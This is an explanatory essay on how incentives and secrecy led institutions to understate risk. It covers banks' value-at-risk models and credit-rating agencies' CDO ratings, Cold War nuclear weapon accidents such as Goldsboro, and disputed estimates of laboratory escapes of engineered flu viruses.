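In August 2007, as the financial crisis began, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Haldane (2009), the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, said in his speech *Why banks failed the stress test* that if daily results followed a bell curve, even a loss of 7.26 standard deviations would happen only about once in the age of the universe. His simpler explanation was that the model was wrong. If a model puts the standard deviation at a fifth of its true value, for example, a loss of five standard deviations will look like one of 25.

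Many of the models relied on data from an unusually calm decade, 1998 to 2007. Over the long run, British economic growth had varied about four times as much as it did in those years, and inflation seven times as much. Regulators asked banks to simulate a once-in-25-years recession. The worst recession in the 25 years to 2007 reduced output by 1.4%, but the record since 1857 suggested that a once-in-25-years recession would reduce it by 3.8%.

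Share prices were more misleading, because their monthly standard deviation in the calm decade was 4.1%, the same as in the whole record since 1693, and only the extremes were missing. A bell curve based on that decade's data would make the crash of October 1987, only 20 years earlier, an event of 6.5 standard deviations, expected less than once in a billion years. Haldane also calculated VaRs for major British banks from the returns on their own shares, and adding the crisis to the data raised them by almost 60% on average.

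Haldane blamed three things, two of which can mislead an honest analyst. One is "disaster myopia", people's tendency to underestimate rare events that last happened long ago. The other is network effects. A bank's risk depends on the health of the banks it deals with, and of the banks those deal with, which no single bank can see. Allowing for trouble at other banks raised the typical British bank's VaR by around 40%.

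The third cause was misaligned incentives. Some years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's bank regulator, held a seminar on stress tests, in which banks estimate their losses in a specified disaster. The officials asked why the banks were testing such mild disasters. The other bankers stared at their shoes when one replied that staff had absolutely no incentive to run severe tests and show them to management. The banker explained that in a shock that bad, staff would very likely lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs anyway, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank.

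The banker was describing the payoff gap. The story is one official's memory of an anonymous remark, and the Bank of England had its own reasons to blame the banks. But the remark implies that banks report less risk when they gain more from a low figure, and researchers can test this.

### Whether banks short of capital reported less risk

Begley and colleagues collected the VaRs and breaches that 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe reported between 2002 and 2013. This gave them 497 bank-quarters (one bank in one quarter). A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate 99% VaR should average 0.63 breaches per quarter.

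| Period | Average breaches per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from an accurate model | 0.63 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

Before the crisis, the banks had only a seventh of the expected breaches, so their VaRs were too high for the markets of the time. Markets changed violently during the crisis, so the breaches then don't prove that anybody had understated the risk. The researchers therefore looked at which banks had the most breaches, and when. A bank whose equity (its shareholders' funds as a share of its assets) was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter had 1.17 more breaches during that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 for the whole sample.

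This result is hard to attribute to risky trading. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, and its losses should still exceed that VaR on only one day in 100. The researchers also compared each bank with its own average, so permanently poor modelling at some banks would not produce the pattern. They adjusted for the average in each quarter too, which rules out market shocks that hit every bank equally.

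Bad luck could still explain the result if it kept hitting the same banks. A bank that was unprepared for the crisis might lose money, which would reduce its equity, and then have more breaches because its model was still out of date. To test this, the researchers compared banks on either side of the penalty threshold. A bank with up to three breaches in the past three quarters can expect to finish the year with no more than four and avoid extra scrutiny. A bank with four to eight will probably face the scrutiny anyway, so it has less to lose from another breach. The incentive to understate risk therefore changes suddenly between three breaches and four, but the quality of banks' models should not. Banks below the threshold averaged 0.28 breaches in the next quarter, and those above it averaged 2.38.

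That is a large jump, but only 24 bank-quarters were above the threshold, compared with 392 below. A bank with eight recent breaches may also have a worse model than a bank with none. When the researchers kept only banks with two to seven recent breaches, the gap hardly shrank (0.50 against 2.48). Low equity also went with a bigger increase in breaches above the threshold than below it, as we would expect if banks were responding to the incentive, but in the full sample this difference was not quite statistically significant at the usual level.

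The researchers could observe breaches but had to infer the understatement from them. Under some simplifying assumptions, they estimate that a bank with equity one standard deviation lower than a truthful bank's would report a VaR about 20% too low. The link between low equity and breaches was strongest when the whole financial system was in trouble. In the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed, a one standard deviation drop in equity was associated with 4.35 more breaches.

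Banks can lower their estimates of extreme losses without breaking any rules. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova examined the reports of 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019 to see which methods the banks used.

| Modelling choice | Reported VaR |
|---|---|
| Simulating random scenarios as well as, or instead of, replaying past days | 10% higher |
| Scaling up a one-day VaR instead of modelling ten days directly | 13% higher |
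| Using more than the required one year of data | 50% higher |

Banks with low equity were about 30% less likely to make these cautious choices, and the softer methods rarely led to enough breaches for a penalty. The 50% figure is the least certain of the estimates because only one bank changed the length of its sample, so the figure comes from comparing different banks, which may differ in other ways. Banks with longer samples also had more breaches, mainly in 2008 and 2009, when years of calm data diluted the effect of the recent turmoil on their estimates. The journal version, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026), adds that banks with a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported less of it to the regulator.

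### Different estimates for the same borrower

Large companies often borrow from several banks jointly, so researchers can compare the banks' estimates of the same loan's risk. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the default probabilities that 15 banks reported to American regulators between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities. Across a bank's loans, a low-capital bank's estimates were up to 1 percentage point lower than a high-capital bank's, compared with an average estimate of 2.5%. For a typical loan, that difference could change the required capital by about a third.

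Each bank's risk estimates tended to be lower, relative to other banks' estimates, when its own capital was lower. Differences in boldness between banks, which might lead some to honestly see less risk and also choose to hold less capital, would not easily explain this. The pattern was concentrated in loans to private companies, where outsiders find it hardest to check an estimate. The low-capital banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates on the loans, which suggests that these banks knew more about the borrowers than they put into the estimates.

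Evidence from Germany isolates the incentive even better. From 2007, 45 German banks gradually moved their loans to a system in which a bank's own estimate of the borrower's default probability determined how much capital the loan required. During the changeover, one bank's loan to a company might be under the new system while another bank's loan to the same company was still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the company's default probability, but only the first could reduce the capital it needed for the loan by estimating low. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower under the new system.

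Those estimates were too low in absolute terms as well. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. Yet they charged higher interest on them than on the loans outside the new system, so somebody at the banks seems to have recognised the risk that the models underestimated.

Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. Banks did not cut their estimates when an existing loan moved to the new system, and underestimation was worst among loans made after the reform. The researchers think the new incentives gradually made the models worse at measuring risk. The banks still understated the risk, because they had evidence for higher figures.

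### AAA ratings for repackaged mortgages

Before 2008, investors and regulators also relied on credit rating agencies, chiefly Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch. A bank would bundle thousands of mortgages and sell slices of the income. The lowest slice took the first losses, and the top slice usually got the highest rating, AAA. Banks then bought middle slices from many bundles and repackaged them as collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), most of which also got AAA ratings. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) describes how issuers paid the agencies' fees and could take their business to whichever agency offered better ratings.

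The top layer of a CDO is safe as long as the slices it contains don't all fail together. Suppose a CDO holds a large number of slices, each with a 5% chance of default, and its top layer loses money only if more than half of them default. In the simplest version of the model that the agencies used, the chance of this is

Φ(−1.645 / √ρ),

where ρ is the assumed correlation between the slices, Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and −1.645 is the point with 5% of the curve below it.

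| Assumed correlation | Chance that the top layer loses money |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 in 750 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 30 |

S&P assumed a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities of the same type, and Moody's used about the same. One person in the business told MacKenzie that a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs built from middle-ranking slices unprofitable. In about 2006, specialists at one agency traced some securities back to the underlying mortgages and got a correlation of around 0.8. They never wrote up the result because they thought their method was crude and rating these CDOs was another group's job.

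The ratings badly understated the risk of mortgage CDOs. For those issued in 2006, AAA implied a default probability of less than 0.01%, according to Fideres, a litigation consultancy. By the time MacKenzie wrote, about 30% of the CDOs issued in 2005 had suffered an "event of default", as had over 40% of those from the first half of 2006 and over 70% of those from the second half. Such an event typically meant that the CDO's assets were worth too little to cover its AAA layers, though not that every AAA investor had already lost money. The AAA slices of ordinary mortgage bundles did much better, since only a few had defaulted, although agencies had downgraded many of them.

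### How much of the error was honest

S&P's choice of 0.3 for the correlation looks less cynical in context. S&P seems to have taken the figure from its model for companies in the same industry, where some people considered it too cautious. An earlier estimate, based on American mortgage losses from 1995 to 2002, had been only 0.06. Critics at the time attacked a different assumption in S&P's model, and MacKenzie found nobody who clearly foresaw the trouble that using 0.3 would cause.

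MacKenzie puts much of the blame on how the rating agencies divided the work. One group rated the mortgage bundles and gave them credit for spreading their loans across the country. A separate group rated the CDOs and gave them credit for diversification again, although the remaining danger was a nationwide fall in house prices, which would hit every bundle. When a CDO contained slices of other corporate-debt CDOs, a single group analysed the underlying debts directly and counted diversification only once. The agencies earned fees for rating both kinds of CDO, so fees alone don't explain why they were more careful with one.

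Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often awarded AAA to a larger share of a CDO than its main model supported. In the 2009 draft of the article, the excess averaged 12.1 percentage points. Among the fifth of CDOs for which the model allowed the least AAA, it allowed 42.6% on average and the agency awarded 69.4%. An honest mistake in the model can't explain why the agency departed from it. Features outside the model that could have justified the extra AAA, such as insurance or an experienced manager, did not account for it either, and the CDOs with the largest upward adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.

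Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments of one credit rating agency. They found that the department that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the department that monitored them afterwards. The two departments had different financial incentives.

Most of the mistakes that nearly everybody made were probably honest. The securitization managers who bought extra homes near the peak, for example, evidently didn't expect a crash. S&P's president exaggerated in telling Congress in 2008 that virtually no one had anticipated the collapse, since the economist Raghuram Rajan, among others, had warned in 2005 about the dangers building up in finance. Incentives better explain the differences between insiders, such as why two banks gave the same borrower different odds of default.

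The size of the effects roughly supports this division. If a bank reports a VaR that is 20% too low, the true figure is 25% higher than the reported one. Adding the crisis to the data raised Haldane's VaRs by almost 60%, though these measured losses on bank shares, not on trading portfolios. However, Begley and colleagues removed whatever was common to all banks in a quarter, so their method would not detect it if every bank preferred a calm sample because it was cheaper.

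### What supervisors have changed

International standards now restrict banks' modelling choices more tightly. After the crisis, supervisors added a "stressed" VaR, which banks must calculate from a period of past turmoil. Newer standards for trading risk base capital requirements on *expected shortfall*, the average loss on the worst days, instead of VaR. This measure distinguishes a bank that would lose $51 million on those days from one that would lose $500 million. But Mariathasan and colleagues point out that expected shortfall can be even more sensitive than VaR to how much past data a bank uses. Supervisors also still count VaR breaches to check the models.

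A 2017 agreement also limits how much a bank can gain from using its own models. The risk total that sets its capital requirement must be at least 72.5% of the total under the regulators' standard formulas. If those formulas implied $400 million of capital, a bank would need at least $290 million, however low its own estimate. The agreement also ended the use of banks' own models for operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud and system failures. In 2023 the US Federal Reserve proposed that large American banks stop using their own models for credit risk too. Banks can still use their own models for trading risk.

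In 2009 Haldane suggested that the authorities should design the scenarios for banks' stress tests, partly because they ought to be less prone to disaster myopia than banks. They now do, but they have their own reasons to prefer good results. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), David Aikman, a former Bank of England economist, points out that a bad result would imply that supervisors had let weaknesses persist. The Bank of England's 2021 test assumed that global growth would fall to about seven standard deviations below its average, and no major British bank fell below the required level of capital. A measure based on share prices implied that the banks would be £50–60 billion short of capital in a severe market fall.

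Banks have more capital than before 2008, and share prices can exaggerate danger. Aikman doesn't accuse anyone of rigging the tests. But the 2021 test largely assumed that funding markets would keep working and that banks would know how the crisis would unfold. It also relied heavily on the banks' own models to estimate their losses. In an October 2020 test by the International Monetary Fund, which does not supervise the banks, about 30% of the world's most important banks fell below a capital ratio of 8%.

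## How secrecy hid the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation

Economists could catch banks underestimating their losses because the banks had to report both their predictions and how often those predictions failed. Outsiders had no such record for American nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The armed services that carried the bombs and the laboratories that designed them judged the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion and kept most of the evidence secret. Declassified documents show that some of their engineers were far more worried than officials admitted in public.

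### Always and never

A government wants its nuclear weapons to explode whenever it gives the order and never at any other time. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, credits the journalist Eric Schlosser with this framing and adds that the two aims can conflict.

Suppose a bomb has several locks, each with a 1 in 100 chance of opening by mistake in a crash and a 1 in 100 chance of jamming in a war. If the locks behave independently, a bomb with two of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of unlocking by mistake and a 2% chance of being a dud. With four locks, the chance of unlocking by mistake falls to 1 in 100 million, and the chance of a dud rises to 4%. The armed services could find the duds by testing, but they might never see the accident that a third or fourth lock would have prevented.

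Early bombs were easier to keep safe because crews could store the capsule of nuclear material separately. In 1957, the United States began introducing "sealed-pit" weapons, in which the nuclear material was permanently inside the high explosive. These weapons were ready for immediate use, but their safety depended on their electrical systems.

In February 1959, General Thomas Power, who commanded the nuclear bombers, called an accidental detonation "extremely remote" and asked for a balance between safety and quick reaction. Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical systems, accepted the same trade-off that month. In a study included in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), Sandia described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", but also warned that an accidental explosion might look like the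 start of a war.

The two sides also disagreed about how likely personnel were to make mistakes. Sandia's engineers called one of their safety devices a "goofproofer", and Air Force officers replied that they had no such careless personnel, according to the National Security Archive (2022). Sandia had its own bias towards "always". Tom Brumleve, a Sandia safety specialist, complained in the 1960s that the lab assigned far more staff to reliability than to safety.

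In August 1958, a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation "approaches zero" if crews used the proper safety controls. Hans Kristensen, who studies nuclear arsenals, quotes a secret Air Force memo from that January. For a sealed-pit weapon with its safety pins removed, the memo gave the chance of a nuclear detonation as 1 in 10,000 in a crash and 1 in 500 if the weapon fell from the aircraft. The briefing didn't strictly contradict the memo, since the pins were one of the controls, but a crash could pull them out.

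### The crash at Goldsboro

Shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs got into trouble near Goldsboro, North Carolina. It was on airborne alert, which kept armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. Each bomb had a yield of about four megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

Sandia's *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961) describes how the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes through a leak in its right wing, then broke up at around 9,000 feet. Both bombs fell out, and five of the eight crew members survived.

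Safety pins held each bomb's arming rods in place, and the crew could remove the pins before an attack by pulling a cord from the cockpit. When the plane broke up, the forces pulled the cords, and the rods came out as if the crew had dropped the bombs on purpose.

| Part | First bomb | Second bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Arming rods, which start a generator | Came out | Came out |
| Low-voltage battery, which powers the arming system | Fired | Fired |
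| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer, which delays the next steps | Ran to the end | Stopped on impact after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery, which powers the detonators | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/Safe switch, which the crew controls | Safe | Safe until impact |

The first bomb landed upright with its nose 18 inches into the ground. According to a 1987 Sandia history that Wellerstein quotes, a switch in the bomb sent the firing signal on impact. The bomb didn't explode because nobody had sent the 28-volt signal that would have turned the Arm/Safe switch to "Arm".

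The second bomb hit the ground before its timer finished. Its Arm/Safe switch read "Arm" when investigators dug it up, but the impact had broken the switch internally and its contacts had never closed. Part of the bomb, containing highly enriched uranium, is still in the ground, and the government bought the right to stop anyone from digging there.

The Air Force quickly told newspapers that the aircraft had carried two nuclear weapons. The papers also printed a statement that both weapons were safe, although investigators did not definitely locate the second one until three days after the crash. Sandia's report praised the Air Force's public relations and noted that the local papers soon dropped the story. The Debrief's *A B-52 Carrying Two Hydrogen Bombs Broke Apart Over North Carolina* reports that the continued digging started rumours of missing weapons, and that the Air Force then denied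 anything was wrong. The public did not learn how far the first bomb had gone through its arming sequence.

Officials were franker in private. In January 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a government meeting that in the North Carolina crash and another in Texas, two wires had failed to cross "by the slightest margin of chance".

### How close the first bomb came

Parker Jones, who supervised a nuclear weapons safety department at Sandia, reviewed the accident in 1969. He corrected errors in a popular account, including an exaggerated figure for the bombs' power, but agreed that the accident was alarming. KVPR's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* quotes his conclusion that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Jones thought the Mark 39 was not safe enough for airborne alert because a B-52 that broke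 up would probably release its bombs in "a near normal fashion" (Lincoln Daily News, 2013), so they would behave as they would in a real attack.

Joel Dobson, who wrote a book about the accident, argued in a comment on Wellerstein's article that no safety device had failed. He said the timer, batteries and parachute had worked as they should when a bomb falls, and the Arm/Safe switch had worked as it should when nobody has armed the bomb. Wellerstein agrees that this last switch worked as intended but calls this "cold comfort". In an internal Sandia film, an engineer says that human error or faults had operated such switches in about 30 other incidents.

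Another reader, Mark Gubrud, replied that 30 mistakes were few compared with all the hours in which the switches had stayed put. He thought the greater danger was a short circuit during the breakup. Judging from a photograph, he guessed that the switch needed a series of electrical pulses, which a random short circuit would be unlikely to supply.

The danger depended on the chance that the last switch would also fail. McNamara later said that the bomb had gone through six of seven steps, but that count doesn't resolve the disagreement, because most of those steps follow automatically once a bomb falls with its pins out. If the Air Force's 1958 estimate of 1 in 500 applied to this bomb, the switch was very likely to hold. Even then, Jones was right to call the design inadequate for a weapon that flew over American towns every day.

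### The 1968 standards

By the mid-1960s, a typical weapon requirement limited the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to one in a million without specifying whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) recounts that Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, noticed this ambiguity. If the limit applied to each weapon, an arsenal of 10,000 would have about a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental detonation, which no politician could defend.

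On 14 March 1968, Walske issued new limits:

| Situation | Highest permitted chance of a nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation before launch | 1 in 1 billion per warhead over its lifetime |
| Accident such as a crash or fire | 1 in 1 million per warhead in each accident |
| After launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 |

For 10,000 warheads in normal conditions, the total risk is 1 in 100,000. Ten crashes of bombers carrying four bombs each would add 40 × 1 in 1 million, or 1 in 25,000, even if every bomb met the standard.

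Walske wrote in his letter that he expected the new limits to add nothing to the weapons' cost or development time. But engineers had no way to show that the older weapons met the limit for accidents. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would have taken about three million staged accidents without a detonation. Engineers couldn't calculate the risk either, because fire can char a circuit board until it conducts electricity, creating connections that aren't on any wiring diagram. Some of the weapons also predated any thorough list of possible accidents. A table in Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* shows that designers had sometimes been required to consider only fire, or only fire and shock.

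In his 1987 Sandia history, the safety engineer Richard Brodie conceded that analysts could not calculate how unsafe a weapon was. Anyone who claimed that the older weapons' risk of accidental detonation was no more than one in a million was therefore guessing, though the true risk was not necessarily high.

Sandia responded by making a bomb's behaviour in an accident easier to predict. A "strong link" switch stays open unless it receives a long, specific pattern of pulses that a short circuit is extremely unlikely to imitate. A "weak link" is a vital part that fails early in a fire, making the bomb inoperable before the heat can defeat the strong link.

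### Bob Peurifoy's campaign

Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, spent much of his career trying to get these devices into older bombs. In the late 1960s he had declined to publish a critical report by Brumleve because its evidence seemed too weak to support its conclusions. But in 1973 he reviewed the bombs that aircraft carried and concluded that many were a serious safety risk.

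Sandia's top managers heard the case for modifying the old weapons in February 1974. According to Stevens, two vice-presidents objected that the proposal would imply that Sandia had been imperfect. They also argued that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones and that the money was better spent on research. Both men could make these arguments without believing that the old weapons were safe. Their view prevailed.

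That November, Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, put the warning in a letter to the government. He asked it to retire or modify seven weapon types and replace four others. Until that was done, Sandia wanted the government to tell the defense secretary about the risks and to keep the weapons on alert only where national security absolutely required it.

Sandia's staff backed up the Fowler letter with a display of burned and crushed weapon parts. Donald Cotter, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear weapons, reacted angrily. As a manager at Sandia, Cotter had earlier recalled a paper by Brumleve and told him to support it with specific cases. Stevens says officials responded to the letter mostly by delaying, asking for further studies.

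Senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvement were acceptable because no accidental detonation had occurred. Sandia's experts found this attitude disturbing and prepared new studies, which identified four weapon types that needed urgent attention. In 1979 the Pentagon accepted Sandia's programme in principle, but only three modification projects went ahead. Brodie was still worried about the same four types in 1987.

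### The Drell panel

By the late 1980s, the main concern was the short-range attack missile, which fueled B-52s carried while waiting on runways. The National Security Archive describes "evasive actions" by senior Pentagon and Energy Department officials when others questioned the safety of the missile's warhead. Senator John Glenn took an interest, the directors of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress, and the Washington Post published the story.

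The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to investigate. In December 1990 they reported that new computer models had shown a greater risk of accidental detonation for some warheads than experts had believed. The panel was independent of the officials in charge but had experience in the field, since Foster had once directed a weapons laboratory.

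By the end of 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had permanently banned the missile from bombers on peacetime alert. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took all the bombers off alert and ordered the withdrawal of most short-range nuclear weapons. The end of the Cold War made these decisions much easier, so they were not due to the panel alone. But Sandia had asked for restrictions on alert 16 years earlier, and the government acted soon after people outside the programme began asking questions.

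### What secrecy kept from whom

The public accident record was incomplete. In the list it published in 1981, the Pentagon gave no location for most overseas accidents and acknowledged that officials may not have confirmed at the time that nuclear weapons were present. By contrast, the Department of Defense's *Appendix I to Technical Letter 20-3* (2023), a once-secret list of accidents and incidents, is 225 pages long. One entry describes a test of an inert bomb in which the wires that set off the detonators fired by mistake.

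In a comment on Wellerstein's article, a reader lists more than two dozen events that the official summary omits, drawn from a book by Michael Maggelet and James Oskins. Many could not have caused a nuclear explosion, because the weapon had no nuclear material inside or had only fallen. Leaving them out of a public summary isn't necessarily deceptive, but outsiders would need data on dropped bombs and mistakenly fired circuits to estimate the risk.

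Even published details could mislead. One account described the Goldsboro bombs as "unarmed" and "without nuclear capsule". Hansen points out in *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen* that they were most likely sealed-pit weapons, so the missing capsule was no reassurance.

Secrecy and divided responsibilities also kept insiders from learning about the risk. For its 1959 study, Sandia had to collect accident data from armed services that were reluctant to share it, and the study recommended that the Pentagon report every accident to the agency responsible for the laboratories. Sandia withdrew Brumleve's most critical memo, "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", and kept a single copy in a permanent file. Stevens thought the memo was unfair to Sandia. He also writes that it could have severely damaged the laboratory's effectiveness, which would be a reason to restrict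 the memo even if it was correct.

In the early 1970s, the chairman of an Army safety committee told Stevens, in front of Walske, that the committee did not recognise Walske's numerical standards. Walske then ordered a special review of the Army's new anti-missile system. Jack Hickman, a Sandia analyst, had full access to the secret reports but did not work for the Army. He found that a single electrical fault could have set off the launch circuits of one of the system's missiles, and the designers corrected the problem.

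There was good reason to keep some of this information secret, because a detailed explanation of how a bomb might detonate by accident could help a saboteur. Stevens himself had recommended removing unnecessary detail from weapons manuals. That argument is much weaker for accident totals or estimated probabilities. Stevens prepared a less detailed version of his history for wide circulation among government specialists, but the Energy Department classified that as secret too. The National Security Archive requested it in 2014 and published a censored version in 2022.

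Because so little information circulated, officials could sincerely repeat that the weapons were safe. Kelly's *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone* reposts a Guardian story that says the US government had repeatedly denied that safety flaws in its arsenal had ever endangered American lives. Jones's memo contradicted this, but the public could not read it until Schlosser obtained it 44 years after it was written.

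### Organisational failure and the clean record

The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the military's own records for *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found enough close calls to favour the view that complex systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody expected, and that backups can add to the danger. The competing view is that organisations running dangerous technologies can make accidents extremely rare through discipline, training and backup systems. Sagan also argued that military organisations learned too little from these close calls, partly because people had reasons to hide mistakes.

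One of his examples is an armed B-52 that circled above the missile warning station at Thule, Greenland. If the station stopped transmitting, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. But if the bomber crashed into the station and a bomb exploded, both would go silent, just as they would in a Soviet attack. In January 1968 a B-52 on this duty did crash, about seven miles from the base. The high explosive in its four bombs detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Arms Control Wonk (2013) notes that airborne alert ended soon afterwards, seven years after Goldsboro.

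The best reply to Sagan is that no country is known to have had an accidental nuclear detonation. American bombs have burned, fallen from aircraft and hit the ground at high speed, and in every case some safety feature worked. This is strong evidence against a very high risk per accident, and it counts in favour of the engineers who designed those features.

The absence of an accidental nuclear detonation doesn't show that the weapons met the 1968 standard. If 30 accidents had each carried a 1 in 500 chance of a nuclear detonation, which is 2,000 times the standard's limit for an accident, there would still have been a 94% chance that none occurred. The officials who delayed Peurifoy's modifications because no bomb had gone off were relying on a record that would have been likely at either level of risk.

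Better switches also do not address Sagan's concern about organisations. In 2007, Air Force crews mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, where the missiles sat unguarded for hours.

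## How laboratory escapes go uncounted and their odds come out small

The Pentagon had files on its nuclear accidents, even if the public couldn't read them, but nobody has a complete record of *laboratory-acquired infections*, which people catch through their work in a laboratory. Many go unnoticed or unreported, so anyone estimating how often a dangerous virus will escape has to start from the few on record. In 2014 and 2015, scientists who started from the same American records produced estimates that differed by a factor of about 40 million.

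They were arguing about H5N1 bird flu, which rarely infects people but had by then killed about 60% of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier of Erasmus MC, a medical centre in Rotterdam, announced that his laboratory had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. This was *gain-of-function* research, in which scientists alter a pathogen to make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new species. They hope to learn which natural strains could cause a pandemic. In 2014 the US government paused its funding for such work on influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, and ordered an independent risk analysis.

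### How one laboratory's risk came out at 1 in 33 billion

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier calculated the risk for his own laboratory. He began with reports to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins that American law restricts. Laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013). Eleven of these involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to anyone else. Four of the infections happened at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. An average of 292 laboratories worked with select agents over those seven years, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years.

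Fouchier calculated the risk per person. The table converts the steps of his calculation to risk per laboratory and uses his highest figure for the chance that an infection spreads.

| Step | Fouchier's reason | Risk divided by | Yearly risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years | – | 1 in 500 |
| Viruses only | None of the infections was viral, so he used "less than 1" | 4 | 1 in 2,000 |
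| Staff numbers | 10 people have access, compared with an average of 34 | 3.4 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Containment | Airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | 1 in 70,000 |
| Vaccination | Flu vaccine prevents about 65% of infections | 2.9 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Antiviral drugs | Early treatment prevents about 80% | 5 | 1 in 1 million |
| Onward spread | Up to 60% of infections would spread in an unprotected population | 1.7 | 1 in 1.7 million |
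| Less virus released | The infected worker is vaccinated and treated | 100 | 1 in 170 million |
| Quarantine | The worker meets one person at most, not about 100 | 100 | 1 in 17 billion |
| Weaker virus | It has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | 1 in 33 billion |

Fouchier called this risk "negligible" and pointed out that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby had used only two of these steps, multiplying the starting rate of 0.2% by a 5% to 60% chance of onward spread. This gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year, as Rozell recounts in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (2015). Fouchier's other eight steps account for the factor of 40 million.

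Most of those steps are probably in the right direction. Reaching into an airtight box through fixed gloves is surely safer than working at the open-fronted cabinets of an ordinary level-3 laboratory, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a risk analysis should allow for the difference. But Fouchier wrote that the size of the improvement was unknown, assumed it was at least tenfold, and called the result conservative.

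### What zero infections can prove

The first of the eight steps treats the absence of viral infections as evidence that their rate is below 1 in 2,044. Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), call this a statistical error. If there are no infections in n laboratory-years, the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3/n, because at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. The record therefore can't rule out a rate of 3 in 2,044, which is nearly the 4 in 2,044 that Fouchier started from.

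The 2,044 laboratory-years also include laboratories that worked on bacteria or at other containment levels. Fouchier acknowledged that this made the infection rate look too low, but used the figure because the CDC had not published a better one.

Fouchier's sample was also limited to one country. Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that viral infections had occurred in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and Britain. They preferred data from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, whose laboratories had three known infections in 634,500 hours of level-3 work. That is about 1% per full-time worker per year, more than 600 times the rate of 1 in 70,000 per person that Fouchier used before allowing for his safeguards. Three infections are too few for a precise rate, but the institute had counted hours spent in the laboratory, whereas Fouchier's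 figure counted everyone with permission to enter, however rarely they did.

### Safeguards that depend on the same thing

Fouchier multiplied the effects of his safeguards together as if they failed independently. But a worker gets antiviral drugs and goes into quarantine only if somebody notices the exposure. Together, the drugs, the quarantine and the reduced release of virus lower his risk estimate by a factor of 50,000. An unnoticed infection would remove most of that protection at once, just as one wave disabled nearly all the generators at Fukushima.

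Suppose one in ten exposures that would infect a vaccinated worker goes unnoticed, so the worker gets no drugs and no quarantine. Vaccination alone might reduce the virus the worker releases by a factor of 1.7, Lipsitch and Inglesby's best guess, instead of 100. If all of Fouchier's other figures are correct, the yearly chance of a pandemic becomes about 1 in 11 million, 3,000 times his estimate. If half of such exposures go unnoticed, it becomes 1 in 2.3 million. Better drugs would barely change either figure, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from people who never receive them.

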